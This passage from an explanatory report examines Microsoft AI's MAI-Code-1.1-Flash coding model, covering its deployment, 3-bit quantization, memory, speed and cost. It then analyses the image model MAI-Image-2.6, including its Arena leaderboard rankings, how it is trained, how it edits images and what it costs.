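If an administrator missed the first step, the new model doesn't appear in the menu, and since 10 September the old one doesn't either, so developers may think Microsoft has withdrawn both. If nobody in the organisation can see the new model, the policy is the most likely cause. If only some people can see it, the cause is more likely to be an outdated editor or a different plan.

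### Using it through Foundry

Microsoft AI lists the model in Foundry's catalogue as a preview, with the version label 2026-08-11. Customers deploy it from there and can pay by use or reserve capacity. Microsoft hosts the model on Azure and sells it directly. Customers have to supply their own harness, and the usual warnings about previews apply.

The model card mentions only Copilot as a distribution channel and describes the model as intended for use there. The catalogue is the better guide to availability, since customers deploy from it. According to the card, later integrations may have different terms, so a firm deploying through Azure should read the Azure terms rather than rely on Copilot's.

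### How 3-bit quantization works

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, and three bits can distinguish only eight. A common method works like this:

1. Divide the parameters into small groups.
2. Find the lowest and highest value in each group, and space eight levels evenly between them.
3. Replace each parameter with the number of its nearest level, from 0 to 7.
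4. Store the lowest value and the spacing once for the whole group.
5. When the model runs, multiply each level number by the spacing and add the lowest value to get an approximation of the original.

If a group of four parameters runs from −0.30 to 0.40, its range is 0.70. Eight levels have seven gaps between them, so the levels are 0.10 apart.

| Original | Stored level | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
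| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| −0.11 | 2 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| 0.04 | 3 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 0.40 | 7 | 0.40 | 0 |

One extreme value can make the rest of its group less accurate. If the last parameter were 4.00, the spacing would grow to 0.61, and 0.04 would be rounded to 0.31. In smaller groups, an extreme value affects fewer parameters, but each group needs its own lowest value and spacing. *Qwen3.6 27B MLX 3bit*, majentik's version of another model, uses groups of 64. If the lowest value and spacing take 16 bits each, they add half a bit per parameter.

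Developers can also keep the most sensitive parameters at higher precision. Majentik left the part that processes images at 16 bits, and *Advancing the Quality-Efficiency Frontier for Coding AI on Windows PCs* (Vijayan, 2026) describes Microsoft's local model as "mixed-precision" and says that preserving quality takes careful calibration. Calibration usually means running sample text through the model and adjusting the rounding so that the model's outputs change as little as possible.

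### Why a 53 GB model needs a 128 GB computer

A byte has eight bits, so the memory for the parameters is their number times the bits for each, divided by eight.

| Version | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 138 billion × 16 ÷ 8 | 276 GB |
| Exactly 3 bits | 138 billion × 3 ÷ 8 | 51.75 GB |
| 3 bits, with majentik's group size | 138 billion × 3.5 ÷ 8 | 60.4 GB |
| Microsoft's local version | Vijayan's figure | 53 GB |

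Microsoft's version is 81% smaller than the original and averages 3.07 bits per parameter. That average leaves little room for extra numbers or for parameters at higher precision, so Microsoft probably uses larger groups, stores some parameters in fewer than three bits, or both.

Besides the parameters, the computer's memory must hold the KV cache, which stores the keys and values the model has computed for earlier tokens and grows with the length of the conversation. The operating system, the editor, and whatever the model builds and tests also need memory.

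*(MiaAI_lab) New Qwen3.8-Flash-Next NVFP4 recipe for 1× DGX Spark* (2026), a post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes how a setup for a different model divides the 128 GB of memory on a small computer. The setup reserves about 28 GB for the system and about 18 GB for a cache of 993,000 tokens. At that rate, a full conversation of 256,000 tokens would take about 4.6 GB. With the 28 GB reserve and the 53 GB for Microsoft's model, the total would be about 85 GB, though Microsoft's model may need much more cache per token because this varies widely between models.

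A 64 GB computer would have only 11 GB of memory left after loading the parameters. Microsoft AI recommends more than 120 GB "for best performance", which in practice means a 128 GB machine. That isn't a strict minimum, so a 96 GB computer might be enough for shorter conversations.

### How fast and how accurate the local version is

Vijayan reports a median speed of 51.12 tokens per second with 120,000 tokens of input on a Windows PC with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip. At that speed, the model would take 2.8 minutes to write the 8,600 tokens it averaged on SWE-Bench Verified and 5.5 minutes to write the 17,000 it averaged on Terminal-Bench. Reading the input and running the tools would take extra time.

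Nobody outside Microsoft seems to have published a speed test of the model, but results for a similar one make the figure believable. For each token, the computer has to fetch all the active parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B* has 10 billion active parameters, twice as many as Microsoft's model. In *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on single Spark*, another post on Nvidia's forum, a user got about 28 tokens per second on the DGX Spark at first, and up to 51 after software changes.

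Quantization therefore helps with speed as well as memory. For each token, the computer has to read about 1.9 GB of the Microsoft model's parameters at 3.07 bits, compared with 10 GB at 16 bits. The DGX Spark's memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second would limit the compressed model to about 142 tokens per second and the original, if it fitted, to 27. Real speeds are lower because the computer must also read the KV cache, which is large in a long conversation.

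There is less evidence on accuracy. Microsoft AI calls the local version's performance "comparable" to the original's on SWE-Bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, but gives no scores. *깃허브 코파일럿, 윈도우서 로컬 모델 쓴다…기기용이 터미널 평가서 클라우드판 앞질렀다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, says the local version beat the cloud version on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Rounding alone is unlikely to improve a model, so luck is a better explanation unless Microsoft also trained the local version further. The test has only 89 tasks, so it could easily fail to detect a five-point loss.

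In other models, the loss from quantization has ranged from slight to severe. Marie (2026), in *MiniMax M3 GGUF Quantization*, reports shrinking a model of about 428 billion parameters from 852 GB to roughly 150 GB "without breaking accuracy", but says the earlier MiniMax M2.5 degraded heavily even at 4 bits. Neither of the tests Microsoft AI names uses images, so anyone who wants to give the local version screenshots would need to test that separately.

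### Downloading it, and connecting it to Copilot

Microsoft AI says the local version is available to download but doesn't state a licence in its announcement. The terms in the model card are those of the services that host the model, so they don't establish the licence for the local version. Before installing the model for staff, a firm should check that the licence that comes with the download allows commercial use. Starting from Microsoft's own pages is also safer than searching for the model, since anyone can upload a recompressed copy under a similar name.

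Microsoft AI promised experimental access to the local model in the Copilot app, the command-line program and Visual Studio Code by the end of October. *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot* (Jaloza, 2026) describes the plan, under which Copilot would automatically select which tasks to run on the computer and which to send to the cloud, starting with RTX Spark machines such as Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra.

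On 4 November, Vijayan showed the local model working through Copilot, searching a project for unused code and writing a plan to remove it. The demonstration proves that the combination works, but it is unclear whether customers could use it by the 31 October deadline. Owners of a suitable PC can check whether they have it now by updating Copilot and looking for a local option.

Copilot's command-line program can also find models that run in Ollama, a popular program for local models, according to 송. Visual Studio has a preview feature that accepts a customer's own model deployments, which GitHub (2026) says customers can use without signing in to GitHub. Both options require software that can run Microsoft's compressed format. For people with less memory, *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (Meswani, 2026) presents a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. At 4 bits each,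 the parameters would take up about 13.5 GB.

Choosing a local model doesn't keep everything on the computer. 송 warns that it doesn't take Copilot offline, and the model's tools may still use the internet. GitHub (2026) offers a separate sandbox that limits which files, networks and passwords the agent's commands can reach. A team that wants a local model for confidentiality should set up this sandbox too.

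Saving money is a weak reason to buy a computer for this model. Local calls have no token charges, but IDC (2026), a market research firm, expected 128 GB RTX Spark machines to be expensive. If one costs $2,000 more than the computer a developer would otherwise buy, that $2,000 would pay for 62,500 cloud sessions at 3.2 cents each, the cost of the example session in the section on costs. A developer who ran 50 sessions every working day would take five years to use them. Running the model locally makes more financial sense for someone who already owns such a machine or needs it for other work.

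### Which tasks to give it, and when to use a larger model

Microsoft recommends the model for everyday work such as writing code, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and answering questions about a repository. Its model card lists English as the only supported language, so teams that write their instructions in another language should test it first.

| Task | Where to start | Reason |
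|---|---|---|
| Fix a reported bug that has a test | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | The test quickly shows a failure |
| Rename or reorganise code across a few files | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | Routine work that is easy to review |
| Find where a project calculates something | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | The developer can check the answer in the code |
| Turn a screenshot into a first draft of a page | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | Mistakes are visible, though they will be common |
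| Build a complete website with a database | Larger model | It scored only 11.5% on Vision2Web's hardest level |
| Change how users log in or pay | Larger model and a careful reviewer | A fault may pass the tests and do serious harm |

Trying the small model first saves less than the difference in price, because failed tasks have to be repeated and take up the developer's time. Suppose a session costs 3.2 cents with MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and 50 cents with a larger model, and the small model succeeds on 60% of tasks. Starting with the small model and repeating its failures on the larger one costs an average of 23.2 cents per task, which is 26.8 cents less than using the larger model alone. For a developer who earns $60 an hour, that equals about 16 seconds of pay. Since 40% of the attempts fail, the saving is gone if each failure wastes more than 40 seconds of the developer's time. The small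 model is therefore a good first choice only when a test can catch its mistakes, so that a person doesn't have to find them.

Copilot can make this decision itself. In one workflow of HydraFusion, an experimental feature, a cheap model writes a draft, and an automatic check determines whether to accept it or pass the task to a stronger model (GitHub, 2026). A successor, Copilot Fusion, combines this approach with automatic model selection and became generally available on 28 October (GitHub, 2026).

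Developers who choose their own model should switch to a larger one after two failed attempts at the same problem, or sooner if the model starts undoing its own changes. They should do this in a new session that opens with a short summary of what went wrong, because changing models mid-session loses most of the cache's benefit. The larger model can come from another company or from Microsoft, which added MAI Code 2 in November.

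## What second place on Arena says about MAI-Image-2.6

Microsoft AI introduced MAI-Image-2.6 by saying it ranked second on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard, ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. The claim was accurate that day. In blind comparisons, people preferred its images slightly more often than the third-place model's, and somewhat less often than those of OpenAI's GPT Image 2. The lead over xAI is the weakest part of the claim. The model probably held second place for about four weeks.

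### From votes to scores

In Arena's blind votes, visitors write their own prompts, such as "a poster for a jazz night in a small café", and choose between two pictures. The site names the models only after they choose (Arena, *How It Works*). Votes cast after the names are visible don't count towards the ranking (Arena, *FAQ*).

Arena then finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes at once. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. If *d* is one model's score minus another's, the expected share of votes for the first model, leaving out ties, is:

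1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Equal scores predict a 50% win rate, a lead of 100 points predicts 64%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. Two models' scores can be compared even if voters have never seen them side by side. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, each lead is 70 points, and the formula predicts that A would win 69% against C. Real preferences don't always follow the formula. If C makes better posters and A makes better portraits, the result depends on what visitors ask for.

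Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. Percentages of a score are therefore misleading. On its art board of 29 November, Arena (2026) gives the best open model, Qwen-Image-2.1, "86% of the frontier score". The gap is about 199 points, so people would choose Qwen's picture over the frontier model's only 24% of the time. Microsoft AI's claim that MAI-Image-2.6 has the best "price-per-Elo" has the same weakness, because the result of dividing a price by a score depends on where the scale starts.

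### The August scores as win rates

MAI-Image-2.6 entered the leaderboard with 1336 points, according to Arena's posts, which TraeAI reproduces. TraeAI's summary wrongly gives that score to GPT Image 2, which had 1381. The table shows the August gaps as win rates.

| Board | Compared with | Gap in points | Expected share of votes for MAI-Image-2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | GPT Image 2 | −45 | 44% |
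| Text to image | Grok Imagine Image 2.0 (xAI) | +20 | 53% |
| Text to image | MAI-Image-2.5 | +79 | 61% |
| Text to image, text rendering only | MAI-Image-2.5 | +91 | 63% |
| Single-image editing | GPT Image 2 | −43 | 44% |
| Single-image editing | Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | −19 | 47% |
| Single-image editing | MAI-Image-2.5 | +19 | 53% |

A lead of 53% to 47% is hard to notice in practice. Someone who tried both models on 20 prompts would prefer Microsoft's picture 10.6 times on average, and it would take about 1,200 direct votes to distinguish that lead from an even split. Arena collects enough votes to detect it. In June, its margins of error for recent entries were mostly between 6 and 11 points. If both models had a margin of 11 points, the gap between them would have a margin of about 16, so a 20-point lead is probably not luck.

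A model's rank doesn't show how far it is behind the leader. In the rankings Arena (2026) published on 5 June, a model from Reve was second, but it was 112 points behind GPT Image 2 and would have won only 34% of pairings between the two. MAI-Image-2.6 did much better when it placed second in August, with 44%.

In editing, MAI-Image-2.6 scored only 19 points higher than MAI-Image-2.5, but that moved Microsoft from fifth place to third. Arena added the model to the editing board on 18 August. By 4 September, it was second there too, according to Microsoft AI.

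Two details weaken the comparison with rivals. Arena tested GPT Image 2 at its "medium" setting and Grok Imagine Image 2.0 at "low", so the ranking may not reflect either rival's best output. The launch score for Microsoft's model also came mostly or entirely from votes cast before the public could choose the model by name, because Arena added the model to the leaderboard on the day of the announcement. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that scores from anonymous testing before a release count as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. Arena revised GPT Image 2's score in May, two weeks after its debut, to reflect the full range of users.

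### Which kinds of picture improved

Arena sorts image prompts into seven categories. Microsoft AI reports gains in all of them but gives a figure only for text rendering, which means getting the words on a poster or label right. It also names portraits, 3D images, and product and branding work as strengths.

*微软发布MAI-Image-2.6图像生成模型，Arena榜单升至第二* (钟, 2026) gives text-rendering scores of 1374 for the new model and 1284 for MAI-Image-2.5, and ranks them first and second. The scores fit Microsoft AI's figure, but the ranks are hard to believe. For them to be right, GPT Image 2 would have to score almost 100 points lower on text than it does overall, and MAI-Image-2.5, which ranked tenth overall, would have to beat every other company's models on text. A chart that showed only Microsoft's models would explain the mistake.

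The gain in art seems to be smaller. On Arena's November art board, MAI-Image-2.6 is 57 points above MAI-Image-2.5, which corresponds to 58% of votes between the two. A packaging designer may notice more improvement than an illustrator, but the difference between 63% and 58% is only five votes in a hundred.

### A second leaderboard with a different order

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own blind votes on images. On 25 August, it ranked MAI-Image-2.6 first for editing and second for text to image, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Image-2.6-Preview takes the top image editing rank* (2026). The previous leader in editing was probably Microsoft's own MAI-Image-2.5-Pro, which had reached first place by 19 August, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Image-2.5-Pro hits No. 1 in image editing* (2026) reports.

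By 29 September, MAI-Image-2.6 was fifth on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, with 1148 points and a margin of 10.

| Compared with | Arena, August | Artificial Analysis, September |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | −45 points (44%) | −23 points (47%) |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | +20 points (53%) | −5 points (49%) |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | +79 points (61%) | +45 points (56%) |

The five-point gap to Grok is well within the margin of error, so the two models are tied on this leaderboard. Microsoft AI's claim to be ahead of xAI holds on only one of the two leaderboards, against Grok's "low" setting. Its lead over Google and Meta is safer, because their best models were 24 and 36 points behind on Artificial Analysis.

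Microsoft AI compared the new model with the standard MAI-Image-2.5 instead of the Pro version, but that choice didn't make the new model look better. Voters on the same board rated the two older models about equally for text to image, at 1103 and 1099. Microsoft AI describes MAI-Image-2.6-Flash as delivering the "same level of quality", but it scored 1105, level with the older models, and people would prefer the full version's picture 56% of the time.

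The two leaderboards can disagree without either being wrong. Arena's visitors write their own prompts, whereas Artificial Analysis supplied the prompts when it launched its ranking, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*. A model that is good at posters ranks higher on a leaderboard where many people ask for them. Settings also differ, since Artificial Analysis tests GPT Image 2 at "high". The two leaderboards also have different voters, whose tastes may differ.

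Scores from the two sites should never be mixed, and even scores from one site may not be comparable over time. Artificial Analysis scored GPT Image 2 at 1339 in June and 1171 in September. A shift in the whole scale can't be the only reason for the drop, because GPT Image 2's lead over HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 grew from 74 points to 151. HiDream's model fell from third to 28th over the same period.

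### How quickly the rank faded

MAI-Image-2.5 entered Arena's text-to-image board in third place on 26 May (Microsoft AI, *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena*, 2026). Reve 2.0 joined on 3 June, and that day's board shows MAI-Image-2.5 in fourth place with 1254 points (Arena, 2026). When MAI-Image-2.6 arrived on 10 August, MAI-Image-2.5 was tenth but still had 1257 points. People liked its pictures about as much as before, but newer models had overtaken it. In image editing, MAI-Image-2.5 fell from second place in early June to fifth by mid-August.

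On 4 September, Microsoft AI still reported that MAI-Image-2.6 was second on Arena in both generation and editing. Four days later, Arena added OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, which probably pushed MAI-Image-2.6 out of second place in text to image.

MAI-Image-2.6 is seventh on Arena's art board of 29 November, with 1333 points. Its overall place may differ, because art is only one of the seven categories.

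| Place in art | Model | Score | Expected share of votes for MAI-Image-2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 1422 | 37% |
| 2 | GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst | 1418 | 38% |
| 3 | GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 1391 | 42% |
| 4 | MAI-Image-2.7 | 1376 | 44% |
| 5 | GPT-Image-2 | 1375 | 44% |
| 6 | GPT-Image-2.6 Flare | 1372 | 44% |
| 7 | MAI-Image-2.6 | 1333 | – |
| 8 | Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1331 | 50% |

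Five of the six models above MAI-Image-2.6 joined after August, and the only one not from OpenAI is Microsoft's own successor to it. IT之家's *微软MAI-Image-2.7-Preview发布，图像编辑AI全球第二* (2026) reports that GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led Artificial Analysis' image-editing board by 27 October, with a preview of MAI-Image-2.7 second. A buyer should read "No. 2 on Arena" in Microsoft's August material as a result from that month.

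### What a voter can't see

Each vote compares one picture from each model, usually after a quick look. This is a reasonable test of whether people like the result, but a firm that publishes images also has to consider properties that a single picture can't show.

| Property | Why a vote can miss it | A small test |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | A diagram of the heart with two labels swapped looks fine to most people | Have an expert check 20 diagrams or maps |
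| Consistency | The voter never sees the same character or product in several pictures | Ask for one product in ten scenes and compare them |
| Bias | One picture of a nurse can't reveal that nearly all the model's nurses are women | Generate 100 pictures of "a nurse" and count |
| Rights | The voter doesn't know what the model was trained on and may not recognise a copied logo | Read the licence terms and search for similar images |

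A hundred pictures are enough to find a strong bias but not a slight one, because a share near 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

### Criticism of Arena-style rankings, and Arena's replies

Henry, who presents a rival benchmark, ImageBench, considers blind voting "great for a vibe check" but unhelpful to practitioners who need to know why a model suits a task. ImageBench combines AI judges with human ratings in categories such as spatial reasoning and truthfulness, which gives more detail, though AI judges can have blind spots of their own. HKU Business School's *AI Image Generation Evaluation Results Released* describes image-model evaluation as being at an early stage, with rankings based mainly on algorithms, AI judges or arenas.

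Arena's categories partly answer Henry's objection. Since February 2026, the site has ranked image models by type of prompt and filtered out vague prompts, but it still doesn't ask voters to grade accuracy or explain their choices. Arena defends its use of ordinary voters by arguing that the best evaluations reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion".

Private testing is a more technical problem, because companies can enter several unreleased versions under codenames and publish the one they like best. Suppose a company tests five equally good versions, each with a margin of error of 10 points. The highest of the five scores will be about 6 points too high on average, because the company picked the luckiest. Arena replies that companies test many variants anyway, and that its site brings this testing into the open. The "preliminary" label also helps, because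 new votes gradually correct a lucky score. MAI-Image-2.6 would still have been second in August with a score 6 points lower, but Microsoft AI has not disclosed how many versions it tried.

Votes can also be careless or dishonest. A fan who recognises a model's style could vote for it every time, even though the names are hidden. Arena removes duplicate votes, votes from users with statistically unusual patterns, and votes where a model's identity has leaked. In May 2026, it found that voters in some of its battles favoured the answer on the left. It corrected for this on its text, vision, search and document boards, but did not list the image boards among those corrected.

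Arena also earns money by selling evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. Its main safeguard is openness. It published the code that calculates the scores and their margins of error as *Arena-Rank*, under the site's earlier name, LMArena. It also shares some of the votes, so outsiders can repeat part of the calculation, but they can't check the votes it keeps private.

A firm can avoid most of these problems by holding its own blind vote. It can give two models the same 100 prompts from its real work, remove the model names, shuffle the order, and have the people who will use the pictures choose. One model should win at least 61 times before the firm calls it better. Winning 61 times corresponds to a gap of about 78 points, almost exactly MAI-Image-2.6's lead over MAI-Image-2.5, so a test of this size would often miss the smaller gaps between the new model and its rivals.

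## Generating and editing images with MAI-Image-2.6

MAI-Image-2.6 can generate a new image or edit an existing one, at an estimated four cents for a 1024×1024-pixel image. A faster version, Flash, costs half as much.

### From noise to a picture

In its model card, Microsoft describes MAI-Image-2.6 as a diffusion-based model, which turns noise into a picture in steps. Microsoft says it trained the model to reduce a flow-matching loss, which measures the error in the model's predictions of how a noisy picture has to change to become a real one.

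Microsoft has not published its formula. In the most common version, each round of training works like this:

1. Take a training picture, *x*₁, and its caption, *c*.
2. Make random noise of the same size, *x*₀.
3. Pick a random number *t* between 0 and 1, and mix the two: *x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t* *x*₁. At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the finished picture.
4. Give the model *x*ₜ, *t* and *c*. The model predicts a velocity, *v*, which is the change that leads from the noise to the picture.
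5. Compare the prediction with the true change, *x*₁ − *x*₀, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error.

The loss is the average, over many such rounds, of:

‖*v*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*) − (*x*₁ − *x*₀)‖²

Suppose one pixel has a brightness of −0.6 in the noise and 0.2 in the picture. The true change is 0.8. At *t* = 0.25, the pixel's brightness in the mixture is −0.4. If the model predicts a change of 0.7, its squared error for that pixel is 0.01.

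To make a new picture, the model starts with noise and predicts the velocity. The software adjusts every pixel slightly in that direction, and the model predicts again from the result. With 20 equal steps, each step applies a twentieth of the predicted change.

A single large step would give a blurred picture. If the prompt is "a cat" and the cat is equally likely to be black or white, the prediction with the smallest average error points to grey. After a few short steps, the half-formed picture leans towards one colour, and later predictions follow it. Microsoft doesn't say how many steps its model takes. It calls Flash an "optimized version" of the standard model, and taking fewer steps is a common way to speed up such models.

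### How the prompt steers the result

At every step, the model receives the prompt in place of the caption it received in training. It learned from pictures with matching captions, so the prompt "a red bicycle against a white wall" leads to different velocities from "a blue bicycle".

Many developers strengthen this effect with a method called guidance, though Microsoft doesn't say whether it does. The model predicts the velocity twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the software exaggerates the difference:

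*v* = *v*(without) + *w* × (*v*(with) − *v*(without))

If the two predictions for a pixel are 0.5 and 0.6, and *w* is 3, the pixel moves at 0.8. A higher *w* makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, but too high a value tends to produce harsh colours and less variety.

For an edit, the model also receives the existing picture. Microsoft says it rebuilt the model "from the ground up" for editing, but has not described how the model uses the picture.

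### A new picture or an edit?

Generating a new picture is a better choice than editing one when nothing in it has to match something that already exists, as with an illustration for an article. Failures are usually visible in the picture, such as three cups instead of the four requested, or a misspelled word on a sign.

Editing a picture is better than generating a new one when most of it has to stay the same. For example, a shop with a good photograph of a mug may only want to change the words on the mug. Microsoft lists removing and replacing objects, updating text and reducing motion blur among the model's strengths. Mistakes are often outside the area that the user wanted to change, such as a slightly different face or a missing button on a coat. Placing the new picture over the old one in an image editor and switching between them makes these mistakes easy to see.

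Microsoft also says the model keeps a picture consistent over repeated edits, but gives no measurements. Small errors may add up over several edits, so it is safer to go back to the original and request all the changes at once.

### Several reference pictures, and facts from the web

MAI-Image-2.6 accepts up to five reference pictures per request, according to its listing on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. For example, a furniture company could supply photographs of a chair, a living room and an advertisement whose style it likes. Reference pictures give more control than a written description, since few people can describe a chair precisely enough for a model to reproduce it.

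The model may mix up what to take from each picture. The chair may pick up the colour of the sofa in the living room, or a person's face may blend two of the references. The prompt should state what each picture is for, and two references are worth trying before five.

Web grounding lets the model use information from the web. Microsoft AI says this makes pictures "informed by relevant, up-to-date information", but doesn't explain how the model chooses its sources or whether the user can see them. It could help with a picture of a building finished after May 2026, which the training data can't include.

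Grounding is riskier for diagrams and posters with facts on them. A calendar of public holidays could look perfect but have one wrong date. If a fact has to be right, the user should look it up, put it in the prompt, and check that it appears correctly in the picture.

### Shape and size

The user can set the aspect ratio (the ratio of width to height) or leave it to the model. Leaving it to the model is convenient for a single illustration but works poorly for a set of product pictures that must fit the same space on a website, because the images may come out in different shapes.

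The maximum image size is 2,359,296 pixels, the number in a 1536×1536 square. Microsoft AI calls this "1.5K" resolution. One side can be longer than 1536 pixels if the other is shorter.

| Aspect ratio | Largest size in pixels | Printed size at 300 pixels per inch |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1536×1536 | 13.0 × 13.0 cm |
| 4:3 | about 1773×1330 | 15.0 × 11.3 cm |
| 3:2 | about 1881×1254 | 15.9 × 10.6 cm |
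| 16:9 | 2048×1152 | 17.3 × 9.8 cm |

This is 2.25 times as many pixels as MAI-Image-2.5 allowed, according to Microsoft's *Build a Production Editing Recipe with MAI-Image-2.5*. It is enough to fill an ordinary 1920×1080 screen. A full A4 page at normal print quality needs 3.7 times as many pixels, so a printer would have to enlarge the picture, which can make small text look soft.

Foundry developers send a prompt to their deployment's address and get back a PNG file. In Microsoft's June instructions for the image models, error 400 means the requested size is outside the limits, and error 429 means the customer has sent too many requests in a minute. Those instructions give the size limit for MAI-Image-2.5, which is lower than the limit for MAI-Image-2.6, so code written for the older model may reject sizes that the new one accepts.

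### What one picture costs, and what 10,000 cost

Azure's price list, *Foundry Models定價*, includes the three MAI-Image-2.5 models but not MAI-Image-2.6, and says that actual prices depend on the customer's contract, the purchase date and the exchange rate. The prices below are therefore from OpenRouter. MAI-Image-2.6 costs $5 per million tokens for text input, $8 for image input and $38 for image output. Flash costs $2.50 for input and $19 for output. MAI-Image-2.5, which MAI-Image-2.6 replaces, costs $47 for output, so the new model is 19% cheaper per output token.

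Microsoft doesn't publish the number of tokens in a picture, but its catalogue lists a limit of 4,096 output tokens, which helps to estimate the number. Image models often divide a picture into squares and count one token for each. With squares of 16×16 pixels, the largest picture would need 9,216 tokens, which is well over the limit. With squares of 32×32 pixels, it would need 2,304, and a 1024×1024 picture would need 1,024. The table uses these estimates, and its last row shows the most a picture could cost if it used all 4,096 tokens.

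| Picture | Output tokens | Standard: one picture | Standard: 10,000 | Flash: one picture | Flash: 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024×1024 (estimate) | 1,024 | 3.9 cents | $389 | 1.9 cents | $195 |
| 1536×1536 (estimate) | 2,304 | 8.8 cents | $876 | 4.4 cents | $438 |
| Token limit | 4,096 | 15.6 cents | $1,556 | 7.8 cents | $778 |

A 200-token prompt adds a tenth of a cent with the standard version. If each reference picture has 1,024 tokens, five of them add 4.1 cents, which doubles the price of a small picture. A firm can find its actual average cost per picture by making 100 pictures and dividing the bill by 100.

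### Standard or Flash?

Flash suits work where someone is waiting for the picture or a firm needs thousands of them. The standard version is better for pictures a firm will publish prominently, since votes on Artificial Analysis suggest people would prefer its picture to Flash's 56% of the time.

Flash costs half as much per picture as the standard version, but it may not cost less per usable picture if far fewer of its pictures are good enough to publish. If one in four of the standard version's pictures is good enough, and one in five of Flash's, Flash still costs less, at 9.7 cents per usable picture compared with 15.6 cents.

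If an employee who earns $30 an hour spends ten seconds checking each picture, that adds 8.3 cents per picture, more than generating it costs with either model. Including that time, a usable picture costs 49 cents with the standard version and 51 cents with Flash. Flash therefore saves the most money when nobody has to sort through the results.

### Is Flash 2.8 times faster and 72% more efficient?

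On 4 September, Microsoft AI claimed that Flash generates images "2.8x faster than GPT-Image-2-Medium while delivering 72% greater efficiency". If that means 2.8 times the speed, Flash would take 10 seconds to generate an image that takes OpenAI's model 28 seconds at its medium setting.

The announcement doesn't give the times, the picture size or how busy the services were, so nobody can check the speed claim from it. Artificial Analysis' *MAI-Image-2 Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis* gives a usable definition of generation time: the median over the past 14 days, including any time needed to download the picture. OpenRouter reports a median of 25.37 seconds for the standard MAI-Image-2.6, but the claim is about Flash.

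"72% greater efficiency" is even vaguer. It could mean that each chip makes 72% more pictures, which would cut the computing needed per picture by 42%, or that each picture needs 72% less computing, which would let each chip make 3.6 times as many. Daily News' *Microsoft Releases MAI-Image-2.6-Flash with 2x Faster Image Generation Speed* interprets the figure as efficiency per graphics chip, which is plausible, but it also gives the speed as twice that of OpenAI's model instead of 2.8 times.

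Microsoft was more careful in April, when its *MAI-Image-2-Efficient* (2026) claimed that a new version of MAI-Image-2 was four times as efficient as the original and included a footnote on how Microsoft had measured this. The new version's price was only 41% lower. Customers pay for tokens, not computing time, so they may benefit little from a gain in efficiency.

Price per token doesn't settle the matter either, because the models may use different numbers of tokens for the same picture. In Foundry, Microsoft charges $30 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT Image 2, $38 for MAI-Image-2.6 and $19 for Flash. MAI-Image-2.6 is cheaper per picture only if GPT Image 2 uses at least 27% more tokens. Flash is cheaper unless GPT Image 2 uses at least 37% fewer.

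For large jobs, the limit on requests may matter more than the model's speed. In June, Microsoft allowed paying customers between 2 and 12 requests a minute for both MAI-Image-2.5 and its Flash version, depending on their tier. Generating 10,000 pictures takes about 83 hours at two requests a minute and about 14 hours at 12 requests a minute. Customers should check their limit for MAI-Image-2.6 before promising a delivery date.

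### Why "price-per-Elo" has no fixed meaning

Microsoft AI also claimed that MAI-Image-2.6 delivers "the best price-per-Elo performance in the world". The obvious way to calculate this is to divide a model's price by its score in blind votes. But the scores have no true zero, so shifting every score by the same amount can change which model has the better price-per-Elo without changing any prediction about votes. The table shows this with the Artificial Analysis scores for Microsoft's two versions and the estimated prices for a 1024×1024 picture.

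| Scale | Standard: score | Flash: score | Standard: cents per 100 points | Flash: cents per 100 points | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1148 | 1105 | 0.34 | 0.18 | Flash |
| 1,070 points subtracted from every score | 78 | 35 | 5.0 | 5.6 | Standard |

The gap is 43 points on both scales, so both predict the same votes.

On the published scale, ranking models by price per Elo point is almost the same as ranking them by price. A model at half the price of MAI-Image-2.6 would beat it on this measure with an Elo score of 600, even though people would prefer the cheaper model's pictures only about 4% of the time. Microsoft's own Flash version does nearly twice as well as the standard version on price per Elo point, so the standard version can't be the best in the world by that measure.

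The result also depends on the leaderboard. In Arena's *See the full Image Edit leaderboard*, MAI-Image-2.6 scores 84 points higher for editing than for generating images from text. OpenRouter lists four more scores from another site, Design Arena, ranging from 1252 for image editing to 1327 for graphic design. Microsoft AI doesn't say which score or price it used.

For 10,000 small pictures, the standard version costs about $195 more than Flash, and people would prefer its picture in 56 of 100 pairs, where 50 would mean no overall preference. The extra cost may be worth it for a company's advertising but probably isn't for thumbnails.

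### What Microsoft trained the model on

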